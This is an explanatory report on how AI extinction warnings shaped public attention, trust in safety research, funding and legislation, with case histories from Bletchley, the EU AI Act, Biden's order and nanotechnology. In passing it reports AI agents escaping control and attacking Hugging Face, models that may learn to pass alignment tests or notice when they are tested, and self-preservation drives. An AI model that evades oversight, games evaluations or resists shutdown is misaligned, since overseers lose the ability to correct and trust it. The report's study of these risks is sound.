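Governments gave present harms uneven attention that year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". But at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk were related to catastrophe, and the fourth was about democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That was a reasonable division of labour unless those bodies failed to do the work, in which case the summit was a good example of distraction.

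### Lawmakers' time

The critics' best remaining argument is that warnings about extinction may take up legislators' time even if they don't make the public worry less about present harms. A voter can fear both deepfakes and extinction, but a committee that spends a morning on extinction has less time for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes the same distinction. It accepts the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the warnings' effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

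A House of Lords committee concluded that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

When Coxon's warning came, the US House had so few working days left before the election that an hour spent on extinction would have taken an hour from other business. But rules or an agency set up for one purpose can often serve another. For example, a requirement to report incidents would cover both an AI that escaped and one that wrongly rejected loan applications.

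Narayanan doubts that distraction has happened at this level either. He says that since Biden's order, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms have often helped each other's causes, though they refuse to work together. A proper test would count hearings, bills and staff hours on each subject before and after a burst of warnings, and compare them with those in a legislature where the warnings got little coverage. Such a legislature would be hard to find, because the warnings of 2023 and 2026 reached nearly all of them at once.

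## Do the warnings help or harm trust in AI safety research?

Public warnings may bring AI safety research more attention, including money, staff, new institutes and press coverage. They may also change how far people trust the researchers to be competent and honest. A single warning can raise one and lower the other. For example, a frightening forecast might persuade a donor to pay for research but convince a newspaper reader that the researchers are cranks.

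Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* reports that after Hinton left Google in 2023, he received more than a thousand interview requests within months, spent two and a half hours at dinner with Canada's prime minister, and briefed a dozen of the British prime minister's advisers in Downing Street. Aaron Brindle, who had long handled his media work at Google, had gently advised him that joining the people predicting doom could overshadow his other achievements. Hinton said he didn't care about his legacy, since nobody can take a good reputation with them when they die. Younger safety researchers can't disregard their reputations the way a famous scientist in his seventies can, because they still need funders, recruits and officials to believe their results.

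### Money and people

Nobody keeps official records of AI safety research, so the best figures come from people in or near the field. Sebastian Farquhar, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated spending for 2017, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated it for 2020. The other figures in the table are from Stephen McAleese, who has written several surveys of the field. Each defined the field differently, so the figures give only a rough idea of its growth.

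| Year | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million spent |
| 2020 | About $50 million spent |
| 2022 | About 300 technical researchers and 100 other staff |
| 2023 | About $46 million from one funder, Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | About 600 technical researchers and 500 other staff |

Musk's donation is the funding most obviously connected to a public warning, though the warning may not have caused it. In January 2015, three months after his remark about the demon, he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which divided the first $7 million or so among 37 research teams that summer. Musk had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the book probably prompted both the remark and the gift.

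Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, later gave far more. Its staff took up the subject in 2015 after studying the arguments, and it was already spending tens of millions of dollars a year before Hinton resigned. The number of articles on AI safety also roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, though they still made up only about 2% of AI research. The field therefore owes much of its early growth to a few donors who had read detailed arguments, rather than to press coverage.

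Headlines may have mattered more after 2022. By McAleese's figures, the number of technical researchers doubled in three years, while the number of people in policy, communication and other non-technical jobs grew fivefold. The warnings of 2023 may have caused this difference by mainly attracting people interested in politics, but the release of ChatGPT at about the same time may explain it equally well.

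AI companies didn't always keep the promises they made when the warnings were getting the most attention. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The company disbanded the team within a year, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received that much. In October 2023, Hinton and 23 other experts asked the leading AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and ethics, but none is known to have done so.

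In 2026, AI agents' behaviour seems to have influenced companies more than speeches did. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after that summer's incidents.

### The institutes and their names

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI on 24 April 2023, a month after the pause letter but before Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. At first ministers presented it largely as a way to help Britain build and adopt the technology. In June they made Ian Hogarth its chair. Hogarth, an investor, had warned in the *Financial Times* that spring against a race to "God-like AI". By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, whose main job was to test powerful models for dangerous abilities. The warnings therefore probably influenced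 how the money was used more than the decision to provide it.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week of November, and Congress later gave it $10 million. Japan, Canada and several other countries followed.

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and that it would not deal with freedom of speech. Three days earlier, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In June, the Trump administration also dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

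The warnings may have helped make "safety" an embarrassing word, but conservatives also associated it with the policing of speech and bias, which has little to do with extinction. In Britain, work on loss of control continued after the government renamed its institute. In July 2025, the institute and its partners offered £15 million for alignment research.

### How much do people trust AI scientists?

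*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares Americans' views of AI scientists with their views of other scientists. It uses national surveys that the Annenberg Public Policy Center ran between 2023 and 2025, each with more than 1,500 people. Respondents rated each group from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities. In the table, a higher score is always more favourable.

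| Quality | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

The public rated AI scientists lowest overall. Their marks for competence were fairly good, only about a quarter of a point below those of scientists in general, but the gap in trustworthiness was more than twice as large. Their worst score was for unintended consequences. People seem to think AI scientists are clever but do not know where their work will lead, or do not care enough about it.

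That is close to what Hinton and Coxon have said about the industry, so the warnings could have contributed to it. The surveys can't show whether they did, because the first one about AI scientists was in February 2024, after the wave of warnings in 2023. The scientists' trustworthiness rating barely changed over the following year, from 2.99 to 2.97.

The surveys also covered "AI scientists" in general, which most people probably take to mean those who build AI. Someone who distrusts them may trust safety researchers more as a result, just as someone who distrusts a drug company may trust the inspector more. Nobody seems to have asked the public about safety researchers separately, which leaves a major gap in the evidence on both sides.

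Ordinary people are also more worried about AI than most experts. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues showed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts short descriptions of things AI might do, drawn at random from a list of 71. The experts thought these developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. When a scientist like Hinton warns about AI, he is therefore agreeing with the public against many of his colleagues. This may make the public more likely to believe him and his colleagues less likely to.

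AI companies are no better liked than AI scientists. The public relations firm Edelman found that trust in AI companies fell from 50% to 35% in the United States between 2019 and 2024, and from 61% to 53% worldwide. In a 2025 Pew survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts Pew asked. But Gallup found that trust in businesses in general to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, when warnings were frequent. Much of the decline Edelman found may also have come before 2023. Neither trend fits a simple pattern of more warnings leading to less trust.

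### What do AI experts think of safety research?

Safety researchers also need the trust of other AI researchers, who would have to use their methods. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

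The results are encouraging for the field. Only 17% of the experts agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% also thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have thought both that researchers should be concerned about the risks and that people overstate them. Experts can therefore respect safety research without believing the strongest warnings.

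Field found that expert opinions fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. Others saw it as an agent that people might fail to control, more like a species than a piece of software, and tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

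The first group knew less about safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among experts who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

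Field infers that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, and suggests that cartoonish public versions of the argument, such as *Terminator*, may contribute. If so, dramatic warnings harm AI safety research by hiding its better arguments. But it is just as plausible that scepticism causes the unfamiliarity, since people who find the idea silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in whether experts thought the risks overstated. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and the sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field attended.

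Field then gave each expert one of four readings. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. None of the readings clearly changed anyone's mind, although the experts found Russell's the most convincing. The Harvard audience changed their views more, but they heard an hour of argument rather than reading for a few minutes. Still, warnings seem to do little for safety research among the people best placed to use it.

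### "All of his predictions have been wrong"

A forecaster who is wrong can lose people's trust, and so can the field people associate with them. Constantin reports that Jensen Huang used this argument against Hinton in his interview with Ezra Klein: "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." According to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026), Huang added that the track record of AI doomers in general was "literally horrible".

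Huang's best example was radiology. In 2016 Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, 董's Chinese-language account of the interview, reports Huang's reply that demand for radiologists has held up or grown because AI lets hospitals handle more cases. Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing. His failed prediction harmed any student who took the advice.

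But that is a single prediction about jobs. Hinton's most important prediction was that neural networks would work, which he defended for decades while most of his field disagreed. In 2012 he and two students, one of them Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest with a network that ran on two Nvidia graphics chips. Much of the present business of Nvidia, Huang's company, grew out of that prediction.

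Hinton replied that his 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity was a risk, not a prediction, and the distinction is sound. If the danger were 10% over thirty years, spread evenly, the chance of surviving the first three years would be about 99%. Huang, who sees no danger, would put it at 100%. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence about which of them is right, and a critic can't fairly treat them as proof that Hinton's forecast failed.

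The same arithmetic should worry Hinton's supporters, because it means nobody can check his number for a very long time. Huang told Klein that the 10% was "not grounded on science", and Hinton nearly agrees. Scribner notes that Hinton had told CNN in August that such estimates were a "wild guess". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Hinton's figure at about 50%, in a list running from 0% for Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Hinton has said his own view is above 50%, and that he gives the lower figure out of respect for colleagues who disagree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that no standard method exists for calculating these numbers. That applies equally to Huang's own estimate of 0% by 2030.

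Hinton's comparison with a bus that has a 10% chance of crashing has a similar weakness. It shows that anyone who believes the 10% figure should not get on, but it gives no reason to believe the figure. A bus company could calculate the risk from its accident records, whereas there are no records of past AI takeovers.

Some well-known forecasts have failed. Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and it wasn't. Others only appear to have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It became an instant bestseller, and a congressman held it up in Congress. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, marked the anniversary by giving away copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". ("So8res" is Soares's name on the forum LessWrong.) A reader who remembers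 only the second half of the title may think the forecast has been wrong for a year, but the title is conditional, and nobody has built the AI it warns about.

Huang also complained that the warnings are "hurtful" and could scare young people out of going to college. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he dismissed existential fears as a distraction. He distrusts the warnings but still supports safety research. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he supported outside auditors and thought companies that could not control their models should not release them. He also told Klein that Nvidia spends 80% of its research effort on verifying its designs, while AI companies spend about 20% on safety evaluation, and that the AI companies should gradually reverse their proportions. Safety would then get about 80%, far more than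 the third of research budgets that Hinton asked for in 2023.

### What a careful review looks like

In October 2026, three researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models. Unlike a headline probability, their review separates what people know from what they don't.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case into numbered claims, each with its own degree of confidence. For example, it rates hidden, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely". It also lists ways the company could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or noticing more often that they are being tested. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low"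 to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They disclosed that their review was fairly light, that they had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

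This is much more informative than "more than 10%" because it includes what the reviewers concluded, why, and what would change their minds. If today's models are safe because their abilities are limited, the reassurance will stop applying as the models improve. The review doesn't contradict Hubinger, whose figure was for the next decade.

A careful finding is harder to turn into a headline, however. Mowshowitz summarised the review in a heading as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. People who remember only that the risk is low will feel safer than the reviewers intended, and those who remember only the doubts about the method may think METR had found a dangerous model.

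METR published two more documents in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which is about AI that speeds up AI research, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it said Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

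This may be a good reason, but the public must then take METR's word for a great deal. In a 2019 Pew survey, 57% of Americans said they trusted research more when the scientists made their data public, and 58% said they trusted it less when an industry had paid for it. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that outsiders can't inspect. She adds that companies report their models' results on alignment tests, but that training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests.

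### Too close to the companies?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

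His point about authority is hard to answer, and Karpf made a similar one about bank supervisors. The point about ties is more debatable. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and it has criticised Anthropic. In May 2026, it found that a section of the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it wrote an updated review after Anthropic planned changes (METR, 2026). But an auditor's independence is supposed to reassure people who can't judge the audit themselves, and a record of criticism may not be enough for them.

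The problem extends well beyond METR. Moskovitz, whose money made Open Philanthropy the field's largest funder, was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major donor to safety research. Many of the best-known safety researchers work for AI companies. These people may be honest, and an interest in a company's success could tempt them to play down the danger as easily as to exaggerate it. But anyone who already thinks the warnings are publicity can point to many such connections.

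### Science fiction and name-calling

People see dangerous AI in films before they hear about it from researchers. This familiarity helps warnings spread, but it also lets critics dismiss them without an argument. One of Field's experts said the top misconception is that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies".

Events can stop people from seeing a subject as science fiction. Hinton told the *Guardian* that people had recently thought rogue AI agents communicating among themselves belonged in science fiction, but that this had now come true. The agents that attacked Hugging Face support him on that point.

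Safety researchers can also resist the imagery. On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI". METR's president, Painter (2026), told the senators in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". The hearing took place partly because other people had given more alarming warnings.

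Names such as "doomer" mark which side a speaker is on. According to Field, the online debate had begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" on one side and "accelerationist" on the other. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get the regulations it wanted. If Republicans come to see every warning as Democratic, safety researchers could lose the trust of half the country, whatever their findings are.

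Views of AI scientists had not become politically polarised by early 2025. Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on a five-point scale, down from 0.48 in 2024. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Political ideology also did not predict whether people supported federal funding for AI research, though it did for climate science. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and likewise found that AI was not a polarised subject, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. YouGov found that liberals' fear of extinction has since diverged from conservatives', which suggests that this may be changing.

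Experiments on other subjects suggest that scientists can warn people without losing much credibility, provided they are careful about which remedies they propose. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist. Participants found him about equally credible whether he reported a finding, described the risks or urged limits on coal plants. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018) reports that people sometimes guess a scientist's politics from the risk he discusses, and that this can affect how credible they find him. Safety researchers may therefore risk more by backing a particular ban than by describing a danger.

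### Grey goo

Bill Joy's essay, one of the readings in Field's survey, was also about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If some escaped and kept copying themselves, they might consume all life on Earth, a disaster that became known as grey goo. Joy brought the idea to a much larger audience in April 2000 by calling for such research to be given up.

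Governments did the opposite. President Clinton had announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative that January, and its budget grew from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010. Joy's essay clearly didn't prevent the funding. It didn't prompt it either, since the initiative came first and its supporters were promising new materials and medicines.

In April 2003, a British newspaper reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo and had asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to look into it. The following year, Charles wrote, "I have never used that expression," and said such beliefs belonged in science fiction. He was worried about more ordinary unforeseen risks, like those of the drug thalidomide, but journalists had replaced this moderate warning with an extreme one.

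The nanotechnology scare still led to useful work. In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a study. Their 2004 report found no sign that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and drew attention instead to loose nanoparticles, which might harm people who breathe them in. It recommended that regulators treat these as new chemicals and that factories avoid releasing them until scientists knew more. Regulation came slowly and applied to products. From 2013, for example, the European Union required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials in their ingredients. No major government adopted the general moratorium that some campaigners wanted.

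In the United States, a December 2003 law ordered a study of the responsible development of nanotechnology, which was to cover self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. But studies of environmental and health risks received only about 3% of the federal nanotechnology initiative's budget in 2005 and about 5% in 2010.

The public hardly noticed the argument. In a 2004 survey of 1,536 Americans by Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie, more than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. More people expected its benefits to outweigh its risks than the reverse, but most had little trust in business leaders to protect them from the risks. A 2009 review of 22 surveys by Terre Satterfield and colleagues found that three times as many people saw more benefit than risk as saw more risk than benefit, though a large minority were unsure. A 2007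 comparison by Michael Siegrist and colleagues, which Brauner and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own work on AI, found that ordinary people saw more risk than experts. The difference was partly about values, and nobody traced it to grey goo.

Drexler and his ideas lost the most trust. In a 2003 exchange, Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that Drexler's machines were impossible and told him that he and people around him had "scared our children". Huang's complaint about frightened students is very similar. Drexler later regretted introducing the term "grey goo", and the kind of molecular manufacturing he wanted received very little of the federal money. Nanotechnology as a whole did well, partly because its leaders had publicly distanced themselves from him.

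AI researchers would find it much harder to separate themselves from the people who warn about AI than chemists did with Drexler. Smalley could tell the public that the machines Drexler warned about did not exist and never would. AI systems already exist and are widely used, and some have escaped their makers' controls. Most chemists also saw Drexler as an outsider, whereas Hinton and Bengio helped found the field they are warning about. Their warnings are therefore less likely to make safety research look like a fringe interest, but if their forecasts prove badly wrong, they could damage the reputation of AI science as a whole.

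## How have these framings shaped law and policy?

Laws hardly ever mention aliens or demons. Framing can still affect them, because a legislator who thinks of AI as a weapon will want different powers from one who thinks of it as a household appliance. Matthijs Maas, who compiled the Institute for Law & AI's catalogue of 55 analogies, describes five stages at which a metaphor can influence what becomes of a technology:

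1. Engineers and investors decide what to build. In the early 2000s, the idea that an electric car was a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested after General Motors had cancelled its own model.
2. Scholars decide how to study the technology. Comparing computer code to legal text helped lawyers to analyse what software does to people.
3. An issue gets onto the political agenda, or fails to. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines did well by describing the injuries, but campaigners against "killer robots" have had less success.
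4. Officials choose among remedies. Early debates about nanotechnology drew heavily on asbestos and genetically modified crops.
5. Legislators define the technology and judges apply the law to it. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called them collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Defenders preferred to compare them to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which would make copyright infringement harder to prove.

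Most of this evidence comes from case histories, which can show that a metaphor and a policy went together but rarely that one caused the other. A frightening image may also not be enough to make legislatures act. Nearly everybody knows the image of the killer robot, yet after more than a decade of campaigning, governments were still discussing a ban in the autumn of 2026.

### What each picture asks of a legislator

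Maas lists what each analogy emphasises to policymakers. He gives inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception for the alien, and a "force beyond human understanding or control" for the god or demon. Both entries give reasons to worry but include nothing a government could do. Only his entry for existential risk raises the question of pausing or halting AI development.

The second column of the table follows Maas. The other two show what a legislator who took the framing literally might propose and which existing laws could serve as a model.

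| Picture of AI | What it emphasises | Likely remedy | Law to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | Inhumanity, incomprehensibility, deception | Containment, and no posing as human | Rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs |
| God or demon | A force nobody can understand or control | Prohibition | Bans on biological and chemical weapons |
| Cause of existential risk | Alignment, and whether to pause or halt | A pause or a treaty | Nuclear arms control |
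| Product | Business as usual, product safety | Standards and liability | Consumer and product safety law |
| Strategic asset | Geopolitics, races between states, proliferation | Subsidies and export controls | Controls on military technology |

Framing AI as a product or a strategic asset has a big practical advantage over framing it as an alien, for which governments have no agency. They already have inspectors, courts and customs officers for products and military goods, so officials can start work immediately.

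However, people can use the same framing to support different policies. Some compare AI to nuclear weapons because they want a treaty, and others because they want their own country to develop the technology first.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes the familiar pictures of AI as part of an "analogy trap". It shows that the European Union's AI Act treats AI as a product that must pass an assessment, as infrastructure and as an online intermediary. American and Chinese policy also mix analogies. The paper objects that product rules usually apply when a company puts a system on the market, after it has made the most important design decisions. This timing is a serious weakness for anyone worried about an accident inside a laboratory.

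Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would rather treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They stress that this is a claim about how much power the systems have, not that they are persons. Their gorilla is another analogy, and it is open to Pope Leo's objection that talking about a machine as an actor makes the company behind it harder to see.

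### How to recognise influence

A law that follows a warning may have other causes. In 2023 and again in 2026, warnings, better models, incidents and corporate lobbying came within months of one another, so the timing of a law is consistent with nearly every explanation for it. Timing is therefore more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying them.

An official who quotes a warning has at least come across it, but may be using it to justify a decision already made. The reasons officials give for a decision are better evidence that the warning influenced policy, although politicians prefer reasons that sound good. The most convincing evidence is a provision that would make little sense without the warning, such as a requirement to test whether a model could escape its developer's control.

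Striking images may have little effect on law, as an early European case shows. In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots whose preamble mentioned Frankenstein's monster and the golem of Prague. Members also asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could be responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected, and the Commission never proposed the change. Its 2021 draft of the AI Act was much closer to a product safety law.

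In 2022, Idaho barred AI from becoming a legal person, and Utah did the same in 2024. Harari asked leaders at Davos about legal personhood for AI in 2026, and Leo addressed it later that year, so their remarks cannot have prompted either law.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing a recording of software imitating his voice and reading remarks written by ChatGPT. Later he read out Sam Altman's 2015 warning about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and recast it as a concern about unemployment, suggesting that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs".

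Altman answered the question about jobs and told the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, a psychologist also testifying, pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment and that Altman had not said what it was. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed the extinction statement.

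The witnesses framed AI differently in their proposals. Altman wanted a new agency to license models above a certain level of ability, and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which is how governments treat most products. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

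In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law with an independent licensing body, legal liability for AI companies and export controls. It combined licensing, which addressed Altman's fear of losing control of AI, with the liability rules used for products and the export controls used for strategic assets. The licensing body closely resembled what Altman had requested, so his testimony probably influenced the outline. But he was both warning about AI and lobbying, and nobody can say which the senators were responding to. Congress never passed the proposal.

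### A sentence in Strasbourg, a clause from Bletchley

In a speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen read out the whole extinction statement, the most direct quotation of such a warning by a head of government or equivalent. She said the window for guiding the technology responsibly was narrowing. She then proposed an international panel of experts on AI, similar to the one on climate change, and offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers.

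A sentence about extinction thus introduced a scientific committee and a subsidy. It cannot have caused the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed more than two years earlier, but there is good evidence that the warnings changed the Act before legislators finished it in 2024.

That evidence includes the declaration from the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and they referred to the alignment problem as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

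The same ten words appear in the preamble to the AI Act, in a passage about the largest general-purpose models. The passage credits them to "international approaches" and adds the danger of models that copy themselves. A preamble only guides how courts read a law, but the Act's binding articles require the makers of these models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 requires signatories to always assess four such risks, including loss of control.

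ChatGPT and the arguments over it may well explain why European legislators wrote detailed rules for general-purpose models, but not why those rules mention machines that escape control or replicate themselves. The warnings are the best available explanation for that.

The summit itself is harder to credit to the open letters. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May 2023, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The extinction statement came out six days later, and Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. Private access to the prime minister may therefore have mattered more than the public statement. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in something after leaving the EU.

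In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction statement, as von der Leyen had. He then told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The statement served as a reason for a new law in the EU and for a research institute and a conference in Britain.

### Biden's order

Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It begins with AI's potential for "both promise and peril". The perils it names are mostly everyday harms, such as fraud and bias, along with risks to national security, and they do not include extinction.

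The fear of losing control appears further down, in the definition of the very powerful models whose developers had to report safety tests to the government. One of the dangers that brought a model within the definition was "the evasion of human control or oversight". Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

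Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press some of what had influenced the president. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard how well software could clone a voice. At Camp David, he had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is an AI that nobody can control, and Reed said it gave him more to worry about. This is about as close as the record comes to showing that a science fiction story affected a president. But Biden's executive order on AI had been in preparation for months, and most of it dealt with ordinary harms.

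### What local officials thought

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports one of the few surveys that asked policymakers the same questions before and after the first wave of warnings. The researchers questioned 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT and the pause letter came out between the two surveys, and the extinction statement appeared during the second.

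| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Want the government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who do | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who do | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be good | 37% | 22% |
| Expect it to be bad | 35% | 55% |

Those are large changes for a single year, and the gap between the parties halved. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the possible causes, but note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation.

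The officials' specific concerns fit that explanation better than they fit a fear of extinction. More surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%) were among the effects they most often expected by 2050. They most favored stricter data privacy rules (80%) and retraining for workers (76%), and 72% wanted rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. They could choose only from the policies on the researchers' list, so some may have had more serious worries that the list did not capture.

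About half the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and these officials have the most reason to rely on a famous scientist's warning. But Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how government should respond to AI, even though they largely agreed about what it would do. A warning that convinces both parties of a danger may therefore still leave them far apart on the law.

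Members of Congress introduced 181 bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before, and state legislators introduced 191. Only 14 of the state bills became law that year, and most of those were narrow, covering subjects such as police use of AI or faked political advertisements. The statutes contain little evidence that the warnings dominated American lawmaking in 2023.

### California says no, then a smaller yes

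California came closer than Congress to turning the warnings into binding law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to guard against disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and to be able to shut a model down completely. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress opposed it.

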